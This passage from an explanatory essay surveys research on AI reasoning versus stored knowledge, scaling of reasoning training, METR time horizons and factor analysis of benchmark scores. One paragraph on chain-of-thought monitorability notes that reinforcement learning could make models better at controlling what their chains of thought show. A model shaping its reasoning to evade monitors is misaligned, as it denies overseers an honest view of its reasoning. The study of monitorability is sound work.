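When the researchers supplied the right documents mixed with some irrelevant ones, all four models tested this way scored 2 to 10 points higher with invented names than with real ones. Gu and colleagues think real names lead a model to rely on its memory instead of the text, which is Karpathy's complaint. But they wrote the invented version first and had a language model restore the real names, so mistakes in that step could explain part of the difference. Either way, the models could reason about facts they had never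 stored, and a model that had learned no dangerous facts could presumably reason about such facts if a user supplied them.

The models had more trouble finding the documents when the names were invented. With one search, GPT-5-mini's first five results included 56 percent of the documents it needed when the names were real and 45 percent when they were invented. A language model had built the search index, and it seems to have indexed names it had never seen less accurately.

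A single search raised GPT-5-mini's score with invented names from almost nothing to about half its score with real names. Searching also widened the knowledge advantage in points, but that measure understates how useful it was. When the model could reason about what it had found and search again, its score with invented names rose to 70 percent of its score with real ones. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share reached 82 percent.

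In the second task, models had to get from one page to another by clicking links, in at most 30 steps. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it reached the target 50.8 percent of the time with real names and 19.8 percent with invented ones. When it could also read the pages, the figures were 52.3 and 30.6 percent. The six models in this task still did 9 to 22 percentage points better with real names when they could read the same content in both versions.

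Stored facts helped here because they allowed shortcuts. In one run, a model had to reach the page on the Brussels metropolitan area. It reasoned that the Ghent page probably links to pages about Brussels because Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. With invented names, it would have had to discover that connection by reading.

These results may overstate how much worse a cognitive core would reason because it lacks stored facts. A core would probably know that Ghent is in Belgium, but the invented names removed even basic facts like this. The models also had ordinary training, which does little to reward working without stored facts.

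### Thinking helps a model remember

Reasoning can also help a model recall facts it has stored. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose thinking can be switched on or off, so the stored facts were the same in both cases. They asked each model 2,000 factual questions, 100 times each. Most of the questions, such as who wrote a certain book, needed no intermediate steps.

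Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both question sets. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k. Multi-step questions did not benefit more than simple ones, but few questions were multi-step.

Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is that writing anything at all gives the model more computation before it has to answer. They replaced the model's chain of thought with the words "Let me think.", repeated until the text was as long as the original:

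| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Meaningless filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Normal thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Filler seems to have provided most of the gain in single attempts, though the comparison is approximate because the figures for normal thinking leave out a few questions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain did not come only from being in thinking mode. On SimpleQA Verified, adding filler improved the answers up to about 2,000 tokens and made them worse beyond that.

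The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to reach. For example, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but got the answer right when it used thinking to list the kings in order. The researchers extracted the facts from such chains of thought, removed any that gave away the answer, and showed the rest to the model with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k, while filler of the same length recovered much less. Filler therefore explains much of the gain on single attempts, but related facts matter more for answers the model rarely finds.

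Recalling wrong facts had the opposite effect. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4 percent of the time when every fact in the chain of thought was right, but 26.4 percent of the time when at least one was wrong. Hard questions probably cause both wrong facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

Reasoning training could therefore improve a model's recall even if the model stored nothing new. Li found a much smaller average gain with other models and questions, so the size of the effect varies. The effect also suggests that a cognitive core might be worse at recalling the facts it has stored, because it would have fewer related facts to draw on.

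### From mathematics to medicine

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) tests whether skill in mathematical reasoning helps a model learn medicine quickly. It compares two 7-billion-parameter models from the Qwen family. One was a general base model, and the other had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, mainly in mathematics and programming. The researchers trained both on about 40,000 medical questions with worked answers, then applied reinforcement learning.

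On five medical tests, the general model's average score rose from 52.8 percent after the first stage to 60.0 percent after reinforcement learning, while the mathematics-trained model's fell from 38.1 percent to 31.5 percent.

To find out why, the researchers used GPT-4o to split the models' answers into steps and check the facts in each step against medical textbooks:

knowledge index = steps consistent with the textbooks ÷ all steps

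The general model scored 64.2 percent and the mathematics-trained one 54.3 percent. The two were almost equal (2.35 and 2.31) on the researchers' measure of reasoning, which was how much each step helped another model predict the right answer. The researchers suggest that the mathematics-trained model's earlier training on mathematics and code may have conflicted with the medical knowledge it was meant to learn.

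The evidence that the models reasoned equally well is weak, because one of the five tests accounts for most of the average. The mathematics-trained model got only 33 percent on a test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25 percent. Its medical training may have gone badly, for instance because examples of at most 1,024 tokens did not suit a model that had learned to write long chains of thought. The experiment shows that practice in mathematics did not make up for weak medical knowledge in a small model, but not that such practice makes medicine harder to learn.

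Reinforcement learning alone raised the general model's knowledge index from 49.7 to 60.2 percent, although the training data contained only questions and final answers. The researchers think the model gained few new facts and instead learned to avoid lines of thought that contained mistakes. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that better reasoning can improve recall.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

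Missing facts could explain the medical results, so a cleaner test of reasoning is to give a model all the rules it needs. In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that fully explained the rules of two deliberately strange programming languages and included examples. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and Befunge programs can run in any direction across a grid.

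The six models did badly on tasks that are easy in Python. In Brainfuck, OpenAI's o1 printed two-letter words correctly about 65 percent of the time but sorted a list of five items only 1 percent of the time. No other model exceeded 13 percent on any Brainfuck task. In Befunge, the models could often print words, but they almost never wrote a working program for factorials or Fibonacci numbers.

Han and colleagues blame pretraining, because a model can often predict the next word from surface patterns without learning the method behind them. They propose teaching models to reason through reinforcement learning on artificial tasks with few symbols before moving on to language.

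The researchers' main experiment used the board game Go on a small board. One program learned only by reinforcement learning. The other first imitated expert players, then had reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying too far from the experts' style. The first program won 66 percent of their games, and 92 percent when the penalty was stronger. The researchers acknowledge that the two programs could end up equally good without the penalty and with unlimited training, so the penalty may explain the result more than imitation does. Learning from scratch is also much easier in Go than in language, because Go has far fewer possible moves than language has possible sentences.

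Some newer models can cope with unfamiliar programming languages, at least when they have tools, contrary to the earlier finding. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) had seemed to confirm that finding. Its best result was 11.2 percent, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge, compared with 100 percent on the same 80 problems in Python. Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested models as coding agents, which can use tools, on four of the benchmark's five languages. The project's page, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 100 percent in Befunge and averaged 99.7 percent across the four languages. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9 percent, but Kimi K2.5 averaged only 11.3 percent.

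Metaprogramming is writing programs that write other programs. For example, an agent can write Python code that generates long stretches of Brainfuck, so it has to work out the translation only once. The strongest agents can therefore handle unfamiliar rules, but they do it partly by turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. A cognitive core would need to keep procedural knowledge, such as how to program in Python, even if it gave up most of its facts.

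### Memory outside the model

Han and colleagues also propose a model design that separates facts from reasoning. A reasoning network would work with a small amount of text at a time, and a separate memory bank would hold the knowledge. While solving a problem, the network would repeatedly fetch what it needed from the memory and save what it had worked out. Developers could extend the system to a new subject by adding documents to the memory.

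In ordinary retrieval, a search tool finds text that resembles the question and adds all of it to the prompt. Han and colleagues instead want the network to learn through reinforcement learning what to fetch and what to save, starting with simple cases. Earlier designs, such as the Neural Turing Machine of 2014, also had a separate memory, but they were often unstable in training because the learning signal had to pass back through a long series of memory operations. Han and colleagues aim to avoid this by making each operation a definite choice, which the training rewards if it helps.

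Han and colleagues propose this design but do not report a trained version. The SynthWorlds results give some reason to think it could help, since the models did better when they could search again after reasoning about what they had found.

### Knowing what to look for

Looking things up works well when the question names what is missing. A model that doesn't know when the USTC Hackergame began can search for the contest by name. The source may also be more accurate and more recent than anything the model could have stored.

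A model reasons badly about a fact it has not stored when nothing in the problem suggests that a fact is missing. Suppose a historian asks how long a letter took to travel from Petrograd to London in 1917, if the writer dated it 20 October and it arrived on 12 November. A model that doesn't know Russia still used the Julian calendar subtracts one date from the other and answers 23 days. The Julian calendar ran 13 days behind the British one, so the letter left on 2 November by the British calendar and took 10 days.

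The model could have looked this up in seconds, but nothing would prompt it to search if it has not learned that countries once used different calendars. Reasoning for longer about the two dates would not help either, because the arithmetic is correct.

Suppose another letter left London on 28 October and reached Petrograd on 25 October. A model that reasons well should detect that the arrival date is three days before the departure date and look for an explanation. Reasoning can reveal a missing concept when the gap produces a contradiction, but many gaps produce only a plausible wrong answer.

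To avoid the first mistake, the model only needs to have stored the fact that calendars have differed between countries. It can look up the 13-day difference. Much of an expert's advantage may consist of knowing what to look up. Karpathy accepts that a core needs some basic knowledge, because a model that had to look up everything couldn't think properly.

Such pointers might not take up much space. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold at most 2 billion bits. If each pointer took a hypothetical 100 bits, 2 million pointers would fill a tenth of that space. Teaching the model these pointers without the details may be harder, because ordinary text usually gives names, places and dates when it mentions that calendars differ.

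## How much further can reasoning be scaled?

Developers can make a model reason better by spending more computing power on pretraining or reasoning training, letting the model think longer about each question, inventing better methods, or collecting more problems with answers that a program can check. They pay for training once, however many people use the model, but they pay for longer thinking every time somebody asks a question.

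Reasoning training probably leaves a model's factual knowledge roughly unchanged, while better pretraining probably adds facts as well as methods, so it matters to a forecaster which of the two has driven recent progress.

### A forecast from May 2025

In May 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked how long reasoning training could keep growing. OpenAI had trained o3 with ten times as much compute as its first reasoning model, o1, which it had released four months before o3. OpenAI did not say what this figure covered, but Epoch AI thinks it was almost certainly reasoning training alone. The earliest version of o1 on OpenAI's chart scored about 25 percent on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with that little training in total would be unlikely to score so well.

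Reasoning training could grow this fast because it started with so little compute. DeepSeek-R1, which did about as well as o1 on benchmarks, used roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning, which cost around $1 million. That was about a fifth of the compute used to pretrain its base model, and less than a hundredth of that used in the largest training runs of the time, which exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

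The total compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Reasoning training is part of that total, so it can grow faster only until it makes up most of it. Growth of tenfold every four months is a thousandfold a year, which gains on the total by a factor of 1,000 ÷ 4 = 250 each year. So:

years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(250)

A thousandfold gap closes in 15 months. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about 170 times less compute than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a gap that would close in 11 months. Epoch AI expected reasoning training to catch up by 2026 and then grow only fourfold a year. It said progress in reasoning might then slow too, unless better data and algorithms compensated.

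When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that the model's reinforcement learning had used as much compute as its pretraining, according to *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an October 2025 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to the same level. The labs say little about how they divide their compute, so outsiders can't tell exactly when the others reached this point.

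Further growth is much more expensive from there. If reasoning training costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total bill from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, an increase of about 9 percent. If the two cost the same, the same tenfold increase raises the bill from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, which is 5.5 times as much.

Ord also argues that reasoning training gives poor returns. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in thinking per question raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in reasoning training raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take about 10,000 times as much reasoning training. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase, which no developer could afford.

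These numbers rest on little data. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and that the slopes depend on a handful of points. Better training algorithms can also change the slope. In one comparison at a much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. OpenAI had little reason to make its early reasoning training efficient while that training was such a small part of the total cost.

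Developers can avoid most of the compute needed for reasoning training by using solutions from another developer's model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning did well on benchmarks after less than 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning, under 0.01 percent of its pretraining compute, because it had first learned from solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. The limits on reasoning training therefore apply mainly to the leading developers.

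### Training or longer thinking?

Later in 2025 Epoch AI tried to express the whole benefit of reasoning models as an amount of pretraining. For OpenAI's models, it fitted a curve that relates pretraining compute to benchmark scores, then used the curve to find how much pretraining an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model:

compute-equivalent gain = pretraining compute needed to match the reasoning model ÷ pretraining compute of the ordinary model

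On GPQA-Diamond, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 was about 9. Across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the central estimate was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more compute to train than their ordinary counterparts, so the gain was very large relative to the extra compute.

The estimate is rough because Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and had few data points for its curves. The gain also depends on how long the reasoning model thinks, which takes compute beyond that used in training. To separate the effects of training and thinking, Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, and attributed about half of the gain to each.

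Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, objects that this gives training too much credit. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers about twice as long as those of its predecessor. Ord used the newer model's results at several lengths to estimate how it would have scored if it had written no more than the older one did. The gains are in percentage points:

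| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

This is a fairer comparison, though it covers only one pair of models and assumes that the newer was trained from the older. The training was still important. Ord says that it taught the model to make good use of chains of thought up to 30 times as long. The older model could not have gained 45 points on the AIME questions just by writing more.

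If most of the gain comes from longer thinking, it adds to the cost of every question, and Ord expects these costs to hold back progress. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, longer thinking also gives diminishing returns and stops helping beyond a certain length.

Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost was still only about a third of o4-mini's. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small distilled models behind some of these savings.

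Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection, that a model has not become less efficient if it writes twice as much to do a job twice as large. The same is true of a programmer who takes twice as long, and costs twice as much, on a larger job. Costs become a barrier only if they rise as a share of what a person would charge, because the model would soon stop being worth using if that continued. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 did not depend on such a rise, but it illustrates the argument with invented data.

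So Ord is probably right about where the first gains came from, but he is less convincing about how soon they must end. For forecasts of danger, the falling cost may matter more than the initial cost, because a harmful task that only a well-funded group can afford to run on a model this year may be affordable to many more people two years later.

### A predicted plateau

The best-known record of progress comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models mostly on software tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

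That steady growth could be the product of two separate bursts, according to Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They treat the horizon as base ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning:

time horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each factor contributes, and a model without reasoning training gets no boost. Each ability follows an S-shaped curve over time, with growth speeding up until an inflection point and then slowing towards a ceiling. If reasoning starts rising quickly just as base ability levels off, their product keeps growing and can look like a single exponential.

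Ge and colleagues fitted this model to METR's results for 15 leading AI models, the latest from November 2025. Base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and they projected that reasoning would reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's trend until about 3 July 2026, then flattens unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. They present it only as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, because their model has more adjustable parameters than METR's and they could test it only on the data they had used to fit it.

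METR's measurements can't show which of the two forecasts is right, because the series ends two months before the forecasts diverge. The last model in the series is Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added on 8 May 2026 with a warning that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) had enlarged the task set from 170 to 228, but only 31 of those 228 tasks would take a person 8 hours or more.

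Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-shaped curve, which matched the existing data much more closely than the two-part model did but has already failed as a forecast. It put the inflection point, where such a curve reaches half its final height, at 6 June 2025. GPT-5 appeared two months later with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the curve implied a ceiling of no more than about four and a half hours. METR's warning about 16 hours indicates that models were far beyond this within a year.

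The record has another weakness as a measure of ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But steady exponential growth in horizons need not mean steady progress in ability, and the growth since GPT-5 has been in the harder range.

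### Pretraining began to improve again

The predicted plateau depends on base ability having started to level off in late 2024. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that suggest otherwise. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's models predict text that was kept out of their training:

log-perplexity = −(average logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next)

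Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a more recent model about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, they are equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent each time.

thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years must have come almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. The score then improved steeply in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser degree to AI doing part of the research.

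If the figures are right, Ge and colleagues described the past fairly well, but one of the two factors in their forecast started rising again soon after they made it. A forecaster who extrapolated only the growth of reasoning training would also have missed that rise.

The figures have problems. Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artifact of OpenAI's measurement method. The blogger thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI had little held-out data and changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief objects that different labs' scores are not directly comparable, but that does not affect a comparison within one lab.

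The long flat stretch is some of the best evidence that reasoning can improve a great deal without better pretraining. It is weaker evidence that factual knowledge stayed the same, because OpenAI measured these scores on its own internal code, and a model could learn thousands of founding years without getting better at predicting code.

Better pretraining also seems to improve reasoning without a chain of thought, which reasoning training does little for. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that models with a lower log-perplexity before later training were better at this kind of reasoning, and that some changes to network design also helped. Reinforcement learning could instead make models better at controlling what they write in their chains of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought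 monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between log-perplexity and reasoning without a chain of thought. Epoch AI had noted in February that this ability seemed to be growing exponentially and that reinforcement learning did not seem to be the cause.

This suggests that reasoning training teaches a model to use many written steps well, while pretraining lets it do more within each step. A model that can do more per step needs fewer steps, and it may solve problems where a long series of small steps would go wrong somewhere. Reasoning training alone can therefore greatly improve a small model, as VibeThinker-3B showed, but it is probably not enough to match the strongest models of 2026.

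Even this doesn't necessarily tie reasoning to factual knowledge. According to press reports that draganover cites, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Looping gives a model more steps of unwritten reasoning without more parameters, so in principle it could improve reasoning without adding room for facts.

### Mathematics, and tasks that no program can check

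Early in 2025, Epoch AI published a forecast of a 3 in 5 chance that an AI would be better than any human mathematician at proving theorems by the end of 2027. The forecast's writer admitted it might seem bold. Given an arbitrary statement and 30 days, the AI would have to find a correct proof or disproof more often than any individual could.

Progress has been faster than that. In November 2026, thezvi noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, obtained with Claude, had been announced. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a program check every step. After giving its models open problems for more than a year, OpenAI switched to the model that scored about 0.76, which then solved one after another. The forecast compares success rates on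 arbitrary statements, which is not quite the same test as solving famous problems, but few people would now expect the mathematicians to do better.

OpenAI links the breakthrough to better pretraining. The new model presumably had reasoning training as well, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, the timing is evidence against the idea that reasoning would stall once the easy growth in reasoning training ran out.

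Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a proof checker can check a proof with very little computation, and the supply of statements to prove is unlimited. Epoch AI worried in May 2025 that developers might not be able to find or write enough problems in other fields. The problems also have to get harder as the model improves.

Many tasks, such as Epoch AI's example of video editing, have no such checker. The software's instructions are online, but the judgement needed to make a cut look right is not written down anywhere, and a person has to watch each attempt to tell whether it worked. In the same forecast that was bold about mathematics, reliable AI office workers arrive significantly later.

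Benchmarks suggest that reasoning training helps with a fairly wide range of tasks. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts and found gains of more than 5 points on most benchmarks, and essentially no improvement on only about 10 percent. A test of creative fiction and GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, showed hardly any gain. Reasoning models did better on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers, so they can improve on some tasks that have no clear right answer. However, benchmark builders prefer questions that are easy to mark, and reasoning training improves performance most on those questions.

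METR's results point to the same bias. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks. They also did substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test, since a program can pass its tests and still not be good enough for a colleague to accept.

But METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels, which suggests that the lack of a checker delays progress rather than permanently blocking it. If horizons double every seven months in every field, a field where they are a sixteenth as long is four doublings behind, or a little over two years. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. A field where they are a thousandth as long would be about ten doublings behind, or nearly six years.

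## Do benchmark scores show one general ability or several?

Forecasts of AI progress often track a single number, such as METR's time horizon. This works well if AI models have one general ability that affects every task. If they have several, one could rise to a dangerous level while the overall number barely moved. Researchers test which is the case by analyzing benchmark scores with methods that psychologists developed for intelligence tests.

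### How to count abilities

Suppose a school tests its pupils in algebra, geometry, history and literature. If marks in algebra and geometry rise and fall together, and so do marks in history and literature, but the two pairs are unrelated, then two abilities explain most of the differences between pupils. If all four marks rise and fall together, one ability is enough. Factor analysis makes this exact by treating each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, called factors, plus a remainder that is specific to the test:

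score = weight₁ × factor₁ + weight₂ × factor₂ + … + remainder

Each test has its own weights, and each test-taker has their own amount of each factor. Factor analysis estimates the values that best reproduce how the scores vary together. Principal component analysis, a similar method, finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between test-takers, then finds further sums uncorrelated with the first. Researchers name the results afterwards, based on which tests have the largest weights.

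In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people's scores on very different tests tended to rise together, and proposed a general intelligence, g, to explain it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component, the single dimension that best summarizes the scores, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance (the usual measure of how much scores differ) in human test results. Psychologists still disagree about why scores rise together. One rival explanation, from 1916, is that each test draws on many small abilities and any two tests share some of them. A general factor in the scores therefore doesn't prove that a single mechanism produces them.

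### One scale for models and benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that there is only one ability. Its main practical difficulty is missing data, because few people run old models on new benchmarks or new models on easy old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They assumed that every score follows the same formula:

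score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability, since σ(0) is 0.5. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and an α of 3, GPT-4 would score 18 percent and GPT-5 would score 84 percent.

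A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The capabilities of two models can then be compared even if the models were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks used. Epoch AI sets the published scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. When the index was new, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

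On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a single number for each model accounts for an average of 81 percent of the variation. Some of the errors are systematic. For example, several Claude models do better than predicted on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified and worse on the photograph-location test GeoBench. Ho and colleagues say they chose a single number for simplicity and that it can't fully describe what a model can do. A highly specialised model may get a low index score even if it is very capable in its own field.

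### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI also compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means the order on one doesn't help predict the order on the other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. If mathematics and coding were largely separate abilities, one would expect a bigger drop.

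Factor analysis gives a similar result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks.

However, these samples mix models built years apart, which inflates the correlations, as Epoch AI warns about its own figures. In a group of toddlers and adults, vocabulary and jumping distance would be strongly correlated, although learning words doesn't help anyone jump. Similarly, a model from 2019 is worse than one from 2025 at almost everything.

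Two studies show that release date and model size explain part of the general factor, but a good deal of it remains. Krakauer took 19 models with scores on five benchmarks and subtracted the score expected from each model's release date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns adjusted for model size.

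Two of the tasks in Kearns's data had a correlation of only 0.11, one of the weakest. One task is judging whether statements about sports are plausible, which takes some knowledge of athletes, and the other is working out who is lying in a logic puzzle. A weak correlation would be expected if knowledge and reasoning were separate, but lucky guesses may have hidden a stronger relationship, because both tasks have only two possible answers.

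Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for what remains of the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. The scores would look about the same in both worlds.

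The contingent explanation fits reasoning and factual recall better. Small models' reasoning has improved much faster than their recall, and Inkling-Small beats Inkling on most reasoning tests despite recalling far fewer facts. A high correlation across all models is compatible with both findings, because most models in these samples differ in many ways at once.

### Signs of a second ability

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind its index. The first component explained about half the variance, and every benchmark that contributed substantially to it had a positive weight. The second component was only borderline significant compared with components from random data of the same shape. Tests of office work and computer use had positive weights on it, while tests of video understanding, visual physics and the hardest mathematics had negative weights.

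The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". It seems to reflect Anthropic's decision to focus on agentic coding. This is mild evidence for the contingent world, since becoming very good at coding did not automatically make a model exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component doesn't separate reasoning from knowledge, because the hardest mathematics and agentic work both take a lot of reasoning and have opposite signs on it.

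Other studies have found different numbers of factors. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models and called them reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Kearns suspects that the comprehension factor was mostly a proxy for model size. Ilić and Gignac found one general factor, which accounted for about 66 percent of the variance among 591 models.

Krakauer reports a split between abilities that would matter more for this question. Among models from 2023 and early 2024, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance on four benchmarks. Among models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, it explained 64 percent, and a second component seemed to separate "depth of search" from "breadth of recall". The later group contained only four models, which is far too few to establish a second factor or to show that reasoning training separated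 the two abilities.

Krakauer also removed the first component from the larger sample and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative. This is little evidence of specialisation, because when five benchmarks contribute almost equally to a component, removing it makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25 whatever the models are like. Here they averaged −0.24.

A more basic reason the counts disagree is that factor analysis can only find abilities on which the models in the sample differ. As the ADeLe Team points out, an ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, explains none of the differences and so never appears as a factor. Psychologists can compare results across decades because people's abilities have a fairly stable structure, but the population of AI models changes every few months, so studies done at different times can find different numbers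 of factors.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by choosing the abilities in advance. Their system, ADeLe, has 18 scales, including five for knowledge of different fields, one for logical reasoning and one for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o followed written guidelines to rate 16,108 questions on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more, according to how much of that ability the question demands. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five human raters.

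A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time, counting only questions that place no higher demand on any other scale. Meta's largest LLaMA model, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. This score doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested.

The profiles also show where a model is likely to fail. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low and its surplus on the third doesn't make up for that.

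In the 15 models tested, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning improved sharply in models trained to write chains of thought, including distilled models with as few as 7 billion parameters. This matches the results from Li and VibeThinker-3B. The method used here tries to measure each ability while keeping demands on the others low.

The ratings also help explain why benchmark scores correlate so strongly. Many benchmarks require abilities other than the ones they are designed to test. For example, one set of civil-service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also requires considerable knowledge. If most reasoning tests are partly knowledge tests, scores on reasoning and knowledge tests will rise together even if the two abilities are separate, much as the 1916 explanation of g suggests.

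ADeLe's success at prediction doesn't prove that there are 18 abilities. Microsoft's summary, *ADeLe*, says that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 percent accuracy. That figure seems to be the result for GPT-4o on a different measure, the chance that ADeLe predicts a higher probability of success for a question the model gets right than for one it gets wrong. Guessing would give 50 percent. Averaged over the models, the result was 84 percent for new questions from familiar tasks and 75 percent for new benchmarks.

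Much simpler versions came close. With only six of the ratings, the method reached 81 percent on familiar tasks. It reached 74 percent with only three ratings that have nothing to do with reasoning or knowledge: how unusual a question is, how long it takes, and how hard it is to guess.

### Four axes

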